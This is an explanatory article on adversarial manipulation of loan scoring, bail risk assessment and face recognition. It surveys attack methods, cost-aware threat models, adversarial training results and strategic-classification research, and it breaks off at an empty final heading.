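# Adversarial manipulation of automated decisions on loans, bail and face recognition

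## Scores, thresholds and the people who can change the inputs

Banks, courts and police forces use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who goes home before trial and whose face matches a photograph. Each model turns a description of a person into a number, and a rule or an official then acts on that number. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately changing the description to get a different number, without altering the model. A loan applicant does this by overstating their salary on a form, and a thief does it by holding a photograph of the owner up to a locked phone.

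Computer scientists have worked on the problem for decades. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, two groups showed in 2004 that altered messages could defeat the linear models in spam filters. In 2013 two other groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks, including those that classify images. One of these groups coined the term adversarial example for an input deliberately altered to make a model err. In the best-known cases the alteration is too slight for a person to notice. Most later research dealt with pictures and text, and its assumptions fit loan forms and charge sheets rather badly.

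### Loans

A lender builds a credit model from its past customers. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter in the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for examining credit card lenders, describes the usual procedure. The modeller gathers good and bad accounts, normally at least 1,000 of each, along with about 750 rejected applicants, and looks for characteristics that separate good from bad. "Bad" usually means something like a payment 90 days overdue or a debt that the lender has written off. The modeller then assigns points to each possible answer, such as owning a home or having spent ten years with the same employer, and an applicant's score is the sum of these points.

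Most scores only rank people. To turn a score into a probability of default, the lender compares scores with the default rates it observes, a step known as calibration. It then picks a cut-off and gives credit only to applicants who score at or above it, though some lenders also set a band of scores in which an employee reads the file before deciding. The cut-off is a commercial choice, since a lower one brings in more customers and more defaults. A neural network can replace the points table without changing how the cut-off is applied, and a lender that sets interest rates by score has several cut-offs.

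The inputs come from applicants and credit bureaus. Applicants supply facts such as income, time in the job, time at the address and whether they rent or own. Bureaus supply balances and payment histories, which other lenders usually update every month. Anyone can type a false number into an application, but changing bureau data requires moving real money or corrupting records held by someone else. Bureau data can also be wrong without an attacker. The FDIC notes that if a bank fails to report a customer's credit limit, the model may use the highest past balance instead, which makes the customer look closer to the limit than she is.

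### Bail

In the United States, a judge decides whether an arrested person goes home before trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge the output of a risk assessment instrument, a formula fitted to past cases that rates a defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. A prominent one is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the programme that helps courts adopt the tool, lists nine factors covering the defendant's age, whether the present offence is violent, any charge already pending, past convictions of several kinds, past failures to appear and any past sentence to incarceration. The PSA uses different subsets of these factors to calculate three totals, for failure to appear, new arrest and new violent arrest. It converts the first two to scales from 1 to 6, and the third to a "violence flag"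 that is either present or absent.

The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) are simple enough to apply by hand. A 20-year-old with one pending charge, no convictions and no missed hearings has one point for failure to appear, which converts to 2 on the scale. He has five points for a new arrest (two for being under 23 and three for the pending charge), which convert to 4. He has one point for a new violent arrest, and the flag for that outcome needs four. If the present offence counts as violent, that one entry adds the three missing points (two for the offence and one more because he is 20 or younger), and the flag appears.

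The scores become a release recommendation only through a separate grid. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises each jurisdiction to draw up its own, matching the two scaled scores to a presumptive level of release, from no conditions to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a violence flag moves the defendant up one risk level. The judge also hears both lawyers, may read the arresting officer's report, and can depart from the grid, although the guide cites a study in which judges usually followed it.

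Whoever writes the charge influences both the PSA scores and the exceptions to them. Someone with a clean record accused of a first-degree violent offence scores very low, so many jurisdictions advise judges to consider a stricter level for certain charges regardless of the scores.

### Faces

Face recognition starts from an image. The software finds a face in it, then computes a list of numbers that represents the face. Engineers call this list a feature vector, an embedding or, in the word that the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) prefers, a template. A second program, the comparator, takes two templates and returns one number, the similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

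similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two face vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge, so a high similarity corresponds to a short distance between faces. The operator sets a threshold, and a pair whose similarity reaches it counts as a match.

Face recognition systems use the comparison in two ways. In verification, or one-to-one matching, the system checks a new image against a single known face, as when a phone unlocks or a website compares a live picture with an identity card. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it searches a database for faces that resemble the new image. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives examples of both at American airports and in police work. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, explains that an identification search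 generally has two settings, which control how many top matches it returns and how similar a stored face must be to make the list. An investigator may then look through the candidates, much as a judge looks at a bail score.

A face recognition system produces a false positive when it matches images of different people, and a false negative when it fails to match images of the same person. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Attackers try to cause one of these errors, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, define the two aims by distance. In dodging, the attacker moves his template away from his own stored one so that the system finds no match, while in impersonation he moves it towards someone else's. Impersonation is the main concern in verification, such as unlocking a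 phone, because dodging would only lock the attacker out. Dodging is a concern in searches for wanted people.

### Who can change the input

| Setting | Who can change the input | What they might want | Who bears a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Applicant, through the facts on the form | Approval, a larger loan or a lower rate | The lender, and an applicant who cannot repay |
| Loan | Broker, through the application he prepares | A completed sale and the commission | The lender and the borrower |
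| Bail | Police officer, through the charges at booking | Stricter conditions, or leverage in the case | The defendant |
| Bail | Interviewer, where the instrument uses a defendant's answers | A particular recommendation, or a quickly finished form | The defendant if the score is too high, the public if it is too low |
| Face verification | Impostor, through the face or image at the camera | Another person's account, benefits or right of entry | The person impersonated, and the organisation that pays out |
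| Face identification | Person being watched, through his own appearance | No match | The operator and those it protects, or a stranger whom the system matches instead |

The table lists opportunities and motives for manipulation, but how often people act on them is an empirical question. The loan applicant and the impostor seek a favourable decision for themselves, whereas a police officer who changes a bail input changes a decision about someone else, who may not know it happened and may stay in jail because of it. Overbooking means booking an arrested person on more charges, or more serious ones, than the facts support. It is an attack when the aim is to change the score, but a careless booking can have the same effect on the formula. A defence that treats the defendant as the adversary misses both the deliberate and the careless cases.

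The manipulator is not always in the wrong. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, point out that adversarial examples can also give people recourse against a classifier that harms them, for instance by invading their privacy. The technical problem is the same whether the person hiding from a face recognition search is a demonstrator or a fugitive.

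### Attacks on the decision and attacks on the training data

All the attacks in the table happen after the model has been trained. NIST calls such attacks evasion, though decision-time manipulation is a plainer name. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the examples from which the model learns. For example, an attacker might plant false repayment records in the data for next year's credit model, which can harm applicants who never did anything unusual. The two need different defences, because cleaning the training data doesn't prevent a lender from approving a loan based on an invented salary.

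Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and internal settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks range between the two. Researchers run white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the strongest possible attacker. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical.

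That ordering does not apply neatly to bail. The PSA's point tables are public, so every police officer, lawyer and defendant has close to white-box knowledge of it. Most details of bureau credit scores, by contrast, are confidential. An ordinary loan applicant knows little more than that a higher income helps, but she may not need to know more. Attackers on face systems often develop an attack on a model they have and hope it also works on the target model.

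A threat model is a written description of who might attack a system, what they know, what they can change, and how much money or effort each change takes. These are assumptions about people and procedures, and a claim that a system is "robust" has no definite meaning without them.

### A scorecard with three features

A small invented scorecard makes the remaining terms concrete. It has three features, all standardised, which means that the lender subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation. Zero is then the average applicant, and 1 is one standard deviation above. Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, rescaled real loan data in this way before they attacked a model of it, since raw loan features have such different ranges. The rule is:

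score = 1.2 × income − 0.8 × credit use − 1.0 × late payments + 0.1

The lender approves if the score is at least 0. Credit use is the share of her available credit that the applicant has drawn. An applicant at (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) scores 0.12 − 0.32 − 0.10 + 0.10 = −0.20, so the lender refuses her. If she overstates her income by 0.17 standard deviations, the first term rises to 1.2 × 0.27 = 0.324, the score becomes 0.004, and the lender approves. If the average income were $60,000 and the standard deviation $30,000, she would have reported $68,100 instead of $63,000.

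Changing her income is only one way for the applicant to reach the threshold score of 0. The score would also reach 0 if credit use fell by 0.25, if late payments fell by 0.20, or if all three features shifted favourably by about 0.067 each. The last change looks the smallest, but she cannot make it because a credit bureau holds her record of late payments. The feasible set is the collection of altered inputs that a given attacker could really submit, and it depends on the lender's procedures as much as on mathematics. For the same formula, every plausible income belongs to the set if the lender accepts the figure on the form. If the lender confirms the figure with her employer, a false one is excluded unless she can also deceive the employer or forge the reply.

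The perturbation budget is the largest change that a test or a proof allows the attacker. A test that let income move by 0.10 would record this applicant's refusal as stable, because her score would reach only −0.08. With a budget of 0.17, the same test would record a successful attack. Researchers who work on images usually measure the budget as a distance between the original and altered inputs, reasoning that a small distance keeps the change invisible.

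Kireev and colleagues argue that attacks on tables of mixed data should be limited by their cost to the attacker, in money if possible, rather than by how small or imperceptible the changes are. Their example is a fraud detector that looks at the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. Nobody can sensibly say whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", and a fraudster who can get $2,000 past the detector instead of $200 has no reason to keep the change small. They also propose subtracting the attacker's cost from what the attack would gain. That cost can depend on the direction of the change, since raising a feature may cost more than lowering it.

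This definition seems better for loans, but the difficulty is now in estimating the cost. Kireev and colleagues reply that the defender needs only a lower bound, since a system that withstands attackers with cheap methods also withstands attackers whose methods cost more. For a form entry that nobody verifies, that bound is close to zero, apart from the risk of being caught, so the budget rules out very little.

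Applicants can also change an input by lying, by gaming a proxy, or by becoming more likely to repay. The applicant who invents $5,100 of salary is lying, so the feature no longer describes her. She could instead game a proxy, changing the measured quantity without changing what it stands for. For example, she could borrow from a relative to clear part of her card balance just before the bank reports it, then run the balance up again the following week. If her credit use falls by 0.25 on the reporting date, the figure in the file is true and the lender approves her, but she owes as much as before. Or she could find a better-paid job and become more likely to repay, a real improvement that a lender ought to welcome.

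An extra 0.17 of income gives the borrower a score of 0.004 whether she earned it or made it up. A payslip can expose made-up income. But to tell gaming from improvement, the lender has to know which changes in a borrower's finances make default less likely, and a model fitted to past correlations cannot show this on its own.

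## Laboratory attacks on loan models

Anyone can attack a three-feature scorecard by hand, because the weights show which changes help and by how much. A neural network with fifty input features has thousands of weights, and no single weight shows how income affects the decision, so researchers use calculus to find the useful changes. They developed these methods on photographs and now use them in most tests of loan models.

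### Three ways to find a change

The standard attacks start from the loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from the known outcome of a case. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, while an attack adjusts the applicant's features to increase it. For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss grows as that feature rises. Computing the gradient exactly requires white-box access.

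The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It looks only at whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, and moves every feature by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original application, x′ the altered one, ∇L the gradient and ε the perturbation budget.

The refused applicant from the invented scorecard had features of 0.1 for income, 0.4 for credit use and 0.1 for late payments, which gave her a score of −0.20. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns that score into a 0.45 probability of repaying. If she would in fact default, the usual loss is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of repaying. The gradient of this loss is p times the scorecard's weights, or 0.45 × (1.2, −0.8, −1.0) = (0.54, −0.36, −0.45), so its signs are plus, minus, minus. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves her features to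 (0.2, 0.3, 0.0). Her score becomes 0.24 − 0.24 − 0.00 + 0.10 = 0.10, and the lender approves the loan.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps instead of one large one. It recomputes the gradient after each step, because the best direction may have changed, and then pulls any feature that has moved more than ε back to that limit. Many versions start from a random point within the budget, which makes the search less likely to get stuck. PGD has no advantage on the scorecard. A linear formula has the same gradient signs everywhere, so ten steps of 0.01 end exactly where one step of 0.1 does. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on a logistic regression, which is a linear score put through the logistic function, and got the same figures to three decimal places.

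DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. It treats the model as if it were linear near the applicant and moves her straight to the boundary. For a linear score with weights w, the move is:

−score × w / ‖w‖²

The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, 1.44 + 0.64 + 1.00 = 3.08. Since 0.20 / 3.08 is about 0.065, income rises by 0.078, credit use falls by 0.052 and late payments fall by 0.065, which brings her score to exactly 0. On a curved model, the first move usually misses the boundary, so DeepFool repeats the calculation from the new point. It also overshoots slightly to make sure it crosses. If DeepFool can change only income, income must rise by 0.167, which rounds to the 0.17 overstatement that got her approved before.

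*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bounded attacks, which search for the most damaging change within a size limit, from unbounded attacks, which search for the smallest change that flips the model's decision. FGSM and PGD are bounded, and DeepFool is unbounded.

### The first test on loan applications

Sarkar and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first study of adversarial attacks on deep networks in financial services. They used 421,095 applications made in 2015 to LendingClub, an online platform where individuals funded each other's loans. LendingClub graded each applicant from A (5 to 8% interest) to G (25 to 29%). Moving one grade could change the rate by two to five percentage points.

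LendingClub kept its grading model private, so the researchers trained a small neural network as a stand-in to predict the grade from 50 features. Its predictions matched LendingClub's grades in 94.46% of test cases. They then altered the 44 numerical features, and an average change of 1.3% per feature made the network misclassify 95% of the applications.

That figure can overstate how much applicants could gain, because it counts every wrong grade as a success, including a worse one. In one example in the paper, an applicant moves from A to B, which would raise her interest rate. The 44 features also include the FICO score, a credit score that applicants cannot edit on a form.

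A changed grade is also not necessarily a misclassification. In image recognition, a new answer after a tiny change is usually counted as an error because a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. But a LendingClub grade is itself the output of another formula. Given the altered figures, LendingClub's own model might have changed the grade too, in which case the stand-in model would have been right. Many applicants are close to a boundary anyway, because seven grades divide a single scale.

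Sarkar and colleagues' own attack is closer to what a borrower could do. They raised or lowered one feature at a time by a fixed percentage, noted which feature changed the most grades, and then altered only that one, or that one and one other. This needs no gradient. The most useful single feature was the ratio of the loan to the applicant's income, which they remark an applicant could change simply by rounding either number. Asking for a slightly smaller loan would change the ratio without a false statement. Altering a second feature as well worked much better, though both versions were less efficient than the best gradient attacks.

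### Categories, fixed facts and arithmetic

A photograph is a grid of numbers of the same kind, and any small change to them gives another valid photograph, but a small change to a loan file can give an application that nobody could submit. A model usually receives a category, such as the purpose of the loan, in one-hot encoding, which gives each option its own column and puts a 1 under the chosen option and a 0 under the rest. A gradient step of 0.1 could produce a loan that is 0.9 for a car and 0.1 for a wedding, which nobody can enter on a form. The applicant cannot change other features, such as the number of payments they missed last year.

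Some features are also calculated from others. An applicant who earns $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month, and pays $1,000 a month on debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 20%. If she claims $66,000, the ratio has to fall to about 18.2%. An attack that raises the income without adjusting the ratio to match produces an inconsistent file. A lender that recomputes the ratio would catch the error without any machine learning.

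Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much such impossibilities distort a test. Their data described network traffic, but like loan data it mixed numbers and categories. The model was a set of decision trees that sorted the traffic into normal use and types of intrusion. Trees have no useful gradient, so the researchers used attacks that need only the model's outputs.

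The HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of the model's predictions on 1,000 records, but the altered records were invalid. Category columns that should have held 0 or 1 held values as high as 247,739. When the researchers forced each record back to one valid category and to whole numbers where needed, the rate fell to 42.9%. They also adjusted the success rate to count attacks less as the altered records moved beyond a plausible distance from the originals. This adjustment reduced the unconstrained rate from 81.8% to 0.12% but left the constrained rate at 42.9%.

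A model can still be vulnerable when attacks are limited to realistic records. In the same experiment, an attack designed for tables changed 89.2% of predictions using valid records. Silva and colleagues combine their measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100, and in the worst case the model scored 73 against the image-style attacks and 13 against the valid ones. A tester who used methods from image research and discarded the invalid records they produced would therefore have rated a very weak model as robust.

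The experiment covered one model with four features and checked each feature separately. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work, so a file with a contradictory debt-to-income ratio would still pass as valid.

He and colleagues take a different approach to realism in a benchmark of five attacks, four models and eleven datasets. They score attacks on how hard they are to notice as well as on how often they succeed, using measures such as how few features an attack changes and how well the result fits the usual distribution of the data. One method they describe, LowProFool, adapts DeepFool by weighting changes to each feature according to its correlation with the outcome, so that the attack tends to change features an analyst would pay less attention to. Targeting those features makes some sense where an employee reads the loan file.

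Their definition of success doesn't suit lending. They count an attack as successful if the model assigns any wrong class, and their example is a low-risk borrower whom the model then rates as medium or high risk. A competitor or a vandal might want that, but an applicant would not. A test for a lender should at least separate changes that help the applicant from changes that hurt her.

### Putting a price on each change

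Kireev and colleagues measure changes to a loan file by how much money they cost the attacker, rather than by distance. Changing the original file x into x′ costs the attacker c, and the attacker gains g if the new file succeeds. One version of the attacker has a fixed budget ε and accepts any successful change with c(x, x′) ≤ ε. The other seeks profit and accepts a change only if g − c is at least some margin τ. The profit-seeking attacker will spend more on a larger loan, so a defence built around one fixed budget may protect small loans well but large ones badly.

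The attack searches a graph in which each point is a possible loan file and a link joins any two files that differ in one feature. The length of the link is the price of changing that feature. At each point, the search tries every change to a single feature and takes the one that raises the model's score most per dollar. On the scorecard, clearing part of a card balance adds 0.20 to the score, and an extra 0.17 of income adds about the same. If the short-term loan to clear the balance costs $40 in interest and a forged payslip costs $150, the search chooses the loan.

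The search works as a black-box attack and stays within valid categories because it never takes fractional steps. On card fraud data, the greedy search found the cheapest possible attack in the median case, but in a few cases the attack it found cost more than 100 times the minimum.

The loan test used HomeCredit, a public dataset on about 300,000 applicants for home loans. Kireev and colleagues selected 33 features and assumed that the applicant could change 28 of them. Blanking out all 28 produced a model that nobody could manipulate under these assumptions, but accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.556, where random guessing gives 0.501. A lender gains nothing from a defence that is less accurate than this model. On a second dataset, about automated Twitter accounts, ignoring the changeable features lowered accuracy only from 0.775 to 0.773, so the researchers tested no further defence there.

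The apparently very low floor on HomeCredit depends heavily on treating 28 features as changeable, though lenders might take it to mean that robustness removes most of a model's value. Some of these features cost almost nothing to change, such as the weekday of the application, which the researchers price at 10 cents. The list also includes credit scores from outside agencies and whether the applicant has children, which is priced at $1,000 on the reasoning that someone could forge a document.

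For those scores the researchers modelled "piggybacking", in which a person with good credit adds the applicant to an account for a fee. They assume that each round moves the applicant's score halfway to the maximum of 1 and costs $10,000. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. They chose the price as an example and say that the model is not fully realistic.

The blanked-out model discards features that cost $10,000 to change as well as those that cost 10 cents. Outside credit scores are probably among the most informative things a lender knows, and a lender that receives them directly from the agency has little reason to discard them. So 0.556 is the accuracy left when a lender distrusts nearly everything in the file. A more useful baseline would blank out only the unverified information that applicants enter themselves. Kireev and colleagues do not report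 the accuracy of that baseline, which could be much closer to 0.680.

Two other assumptions affect the results. The first is that raising stated income by a dollar costs the attacker a dollar, although entering a false number on an unverified form is free. The second is that the attacker gains the whole amount of the loan, which is why the average profit on HomeCredit was between $400,000 and $600,000 per successful attack. This second assumption fits a fraudster who never intends to repay, but the gain is much smaller and harder to define for a family that exaggerates its income and then pays the mortgage for 25 years.

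### Training on attacked applications

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the modeller generates attacks during training and teaches the model the correct answer for them. In the full version, the modeller looks for weights that minimise the loss under the worst change the attacker is allowed to make, and has to compute new attacks as the weights change. To save computation, the modeller can instead generate attacked files and mix them into the ordinary training data.

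Sarkar and colleagues noticed that a network trained against one attack could still be fooled by another. They trained a series of networks and, in each round, gave more weight to whichever attack was lowering accuracy the most. Over ten rounds, the share of loan applications graded correctly under the worst attack rose from 50% to 70%.

Niewzwaag and colleagues, at the University of Twente, tested the easier form of attack more thoroughly. They used nearly 400,000 LendingClub loans and predicted whether the borrower had repaid, so their models weren't imitating another model's grades. Besides the logistic regression, they trained an ordinary neural network and a transformer, a type of network that learns how much weight to give the other features when processing each one. Their gradient attacks could change only four numbers: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on cards and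 similar credit lines, and the share of that credit in use.

The limits are sensible but generous. The attacks change the ratio and the income separately, and a lender would normally get the last two figures from a credit bureau. FGSM and PGD could change a value by up to 0.1 on a scale where 0 is the lowest value in the data and 1 is the highest. If the highest income left after cleaning were $250,000 and the lowest close to zero, an attack could misstate income by about $25,000, in a population with a median income of $64,000.

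The undefended transformer caught 75.9% of the borrowers who went on to default, a share known as recall. FGSM and PGD reduced recall to 65.6%, and DeepFool reduced it to 50.5%. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, DeepFool caused the model to pass about 3,100 more defaulters. The size of DeepFool's effect is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives a second set of results for the same model and attack, in which recall fell only from 75.8% to 60.2%. It is also odd that the model still detected half of the defaulters, since DeepFool has no limit on the size of its changes. Perhaps changing the four numbers within their valid ranges could not move these borrowers across the model's decision boundary, or the search sometimes failed.

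Oddly, training the transformer partly on FGSM files made it better at judging falsified applications than honest ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues rank models mainly by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The undefended transformer had an AUC of 0.905 on ordinary files and 0.868 under FGSM. After training on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% FGSM files, its AUC under FGSM was 0.980.

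An attack that only hid information could not have this effect. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the changeable features by a fixed amount, and that the trained model partly learns to recognise the shift. In their results, the undefended transformer correctly classified 0.840 of repaid loans under every gradient attack, exactly the same share as with no attack, so the attacks seem to have altered only the files of defaulters. If so, any sign of tampering in this test identified a defaulter with certainty. Real borrowers who repay also round up their salaries, which would make the sign far less reliable.

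After FGSM training, the logistic regression caught 0.710 of defaulters on ordinary files and 0.868 on files altered by FGSM. In a linear model, a gradient step towards approval raises every attacked defaulter's approval score, so an attack computed against that model can never make it catch more of them. The altered files must therefore have come from an attack on some other model, most likely the undefended one. An attacker who recomputed the step against the new model would have lowered recall below 0.710. The study evaluated every model the same way, so the same problem probably affects the transformer's 0.980.

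FGSM training also made the transformer miss more defaulters among applicants who had told the truth. On these ordinary files, its recall of defaulters fell from 0.759 to 0.684, even though its accuracy rose from 0.824 to 0.846. Accuracy mainly reflects how the model treats borrowers who repay, because they are the majority. Niewzwaag and colleagues present the higher accuracy as a sign that robustness need not reduce performance, but they also say that missing a default usually costs more than refusing a good loan.

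Training on DeepFool gave less striking results, with an AUC of 0.907 under attack and 0.903 without. Niewzwaag and colleagues interpret this as a real hardening of the decision boundary, since DeepFool's changes differ in size from one applicant to the next and give the model no fixed pattern to learn. Their own replication on data from Prosper, another lending platform, casts some doubt on that interpretation. The neural network trained on DeepFool reached an AUC of 0.756 under DeepFool and only 0.697 on unaltered files. The model again did better on altered files, so it may have learned to recognise DeepFool's changes as well.

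The researchers also tested cruder changes, randomly pushing some values to their minimum or maximum and swapping some categories, which resembles data errors more than strategy. Models trained on gradient attacks did no better against these changes than undefended models. Training on a mixture of all the attacks gave the most even results. The transformer trained this way caught 75.0% of defaulters on ordinary files and 75.6% under DeepFool. It looks like the best of the tested options for a lender, though the doubts about how the attacks were computed apply to it as well.

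Kireev and colleagues also found that a defence's success depended on which attacker the modeller had in mind. Their search for attacks was too slow to run during training, so they loosened the limits on the attacker until a form of PGD could generate the attacks instead. On HomeCredit, training against an attacker with a fixed budget did little to stop one who sought profit, and at one setting it increased the attacker's average profit. Training against a profit-seeking attacker worked better against profit-seekers and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget. With a very large profit margin, it cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy, but the choice of margin depends on the same invented prices.

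Adversarial training can make a loan model resist the changes its makers anticipated, but the Twente figures don't show whether the model would resist an applicant who adapts to it. A lender that uses this defence should repeat every attack against the finished model and track recall on ordinary files as well as accuracy.

### Stand-in models and public files

Banks do not publish their credit models, so outside researchers attack copies. A copy can agree with the original on nearly every real application and still react differently to a small change, because agreement on real applications is weak evidence of agreement on altered ones. An attack that works on the copy may also work on the original, but nobody outside the lender can check. The lender may also follow the model with a manual review or an income check that no copy includes.

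Model quality also varies widely between public datasets. The Twente models reached an AUC of about 0.90 on LendingClub data but only 0.70 to 0.71 on Prosper data. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports an AUC of 0.735 before any attack on another set of credit defaults. An AUC near 0.90 is high enough to suggest that some column in the LendingClub subset may give away the outcome. If so, the way the LendingClub models respond to attacks would be a poor guide to how a working lender's model would respond.

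Repayment data cover only people who got a loan, so every defaulter in the Twente test had already passed LendingClub's screening. Applicants who would be refused if they applied honestly have the strongest reason to falsify their applications, but there is no record of whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Laboratory results also depend on how many people the researchers assume will cheat. Baviskar found that FGSM with a budget of 0.05 lowered AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, and reports that attacks raised the portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. Expected loss is the probability of default times the amount owed times the share the lender would not recover, added up over all loans. The calculation applies the attack to the whole test set. If only one applicant in a hundred altered her file, and the effect were proportional, the loss would rise by about 0.05%. The Twente test's figure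 of 3,100 additional defaulters likewise depends on the assumption that every defaulter falsifies four numbers with the help of the model's gradient.

Even before the attacks falsified them, the "clean" files may have contained false incomes. LendingClub's data have a column recording whether anyone verified the borrower's income, which means that for some borrowers nobody did. The models were trained on whatever income those borrowers reported, as if it were true.

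## How applicants respond when they know the rule

The laboratory attacks on loan models relied on gradients and automated searches. A loan applicant has only a rough idea of what lenders look for, limited money and her own reasons for wanting approval. Theorists have tried to predict how applicants will behave, and a team of economists tested this in an experiment that paid more than 1,500 people in Kenya.

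### A game with two moves

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their features in response to the rule. Hardt and colleagues gave an early account of it in 2016, and most later work keeps the same assumptions. The lender moves first by publishing its rule. Each applicant then picks the change to her file that leaves her best off. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, write this as choosing x′ to maximise:

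γ · f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here x is her honest file and x′ is the one she submits. f(x′) is 1 if the lender approves and 0 if it refuses, γ is what approval is worth to her, and c is the cost of the change. She never spends more than γ, and she stops at the cut-off because a higher score would cost more and gain her nothing. The lender anticipates this and chooses the rule that will make the fewest mistakes once everyone has responded.

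Suppose approval is worth $500 to each of five applicants, and every 0.1 added to a score costs $100. Applicants with an honest score of at least 0 would repay, and the others would default.

| Applicant | Honest score | Would repay | Cut-off at 0 | Cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | No | Refused, since approval would cost $600 | Refused |
| B | −0.3 | No | Approved after spending $300 | Refused, since approval would cost $800 |
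| C | 0.1 | Yes | Approved | Approved after spending $400 |
| D | 0.3 | Yes | Approved | Approved after spending $200 |
| E | 0.7 | Yes | Approved | Approved |

With the cut-off at 0, B inflates his score to get a loan and then defaults. Nobody whose honest score is below 0 can reach a cut-off of 0.5, so the lender makes no mistakes there, provided that C and D also inflate their scores. Doing so costs them $600 in total. If they submit honest files instead, the lender refuses them both, although both would have repaid.

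This cost is usually called the social burden, the average amount that people who deserve approval must spend to get it. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 increases it from nothing to $200 for each of the three creditworthy applicants. Milli and colleagues and Hu and colleagues studied such costs in separate 2019 papers, and Hu's group let the price of a change vary from person to person. For example, suppose D has no relative who can lend him money, so each 0.1 added to his score costs him $300. Reaching 0.5 would now cost $600, more than the loan is worth to him, so he gives up. The lender approves C and refuses D, even though D had the better honest score. If poverty makes changes more expensive, raising the cut-off will turn away more poor applicants than rich ones with the same chance of repaying.

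### The experiment in Nairobi

Applying the theory requires knowing how much effort or money each change takes. The figures in the example above were invented, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) collected real measurements in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They believe their study was the first to deploy a rule designed to withstand gaming and test it on people with a reason to game it.

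The researchers worked in Kenya, where 27% of adults had an outstanding "digital credit" loan at the time. Digital lenders offer small loans through an app that records how customers use their phones and turns the record into a credit score. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to what their phone use suggested about them, such as whether they had a high income. Weekly payments were similar to a typical digital loan, about $5.

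The 1,557 participants were adults in Nairobi who owned smartphones. The app recorded over 1,000 measures of their behaviour, including calls, texts, battery level and which other apps they used. Each week it offered every participant a "challenge". In control weeks the participant got a fixed payment whatever she did. In other weeks a simple challenge paid her for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (Ksh), or about 12 US cents, for each incoming call. In the final stage the app offered up to 1,000 Ksh if it "guessed" that she was a high earner or had some other trait.

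The researchers wanted participants to game the system. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports that focus groups looked for the best ways to change each behaviour, and that every participant heard a discussion of such methods when they joined. Participants also broke no rules, whereas a borrower who invents a salary may be committing fraud. In these respects, the experiment probably encouraged more gaming than an ordinary lender would see.

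### Estimating what a change costs

The simple challenges revealed the costs. Björkegren and his co-authors assume that changing a behaviour by d costs a participant ½ · k · d², where k is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. The first few extra texts are then easy to send, and each further one is more of a nuisance. If the app pays b per text, she gains b · d, and the best choice is:

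d = b / k

Because the researchers set b at random and observed d, they could solve for k, which was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A payment of one cent per action should therefore produce about 29 extra texts but only two extra calls. Receiving a call was harder to arrange than making one, with a k of 1.11. For the average length of a call, the estimate of k exceeded three million, so paying people to lengthen their calls had almost no effect.

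The ranking is believable, but many of the individual estimates are imprecise. Paying one cent per text produced an estimated 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16.1, so that result could be due to chance. A joint test of the behaviours showed a clear response to payment. People also appeared to respond less to deductions than to rewards, a difference the formula does not account for.

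Participants also differed in gaming ability. Those in the top tenth found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as those in the bottom tenth. These differences matter more to a lender than the average response. If everyone sent exactly ten extra texts, the lender could subtract ten from every count and lose no information. If some people add fifty and others none, the lender can no longer use the count to tell applicants apart as it did before. In principle, gaming can even help the lender if the people who find it easy are also the ones who repay.

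### The ordinary rule and the robust rule

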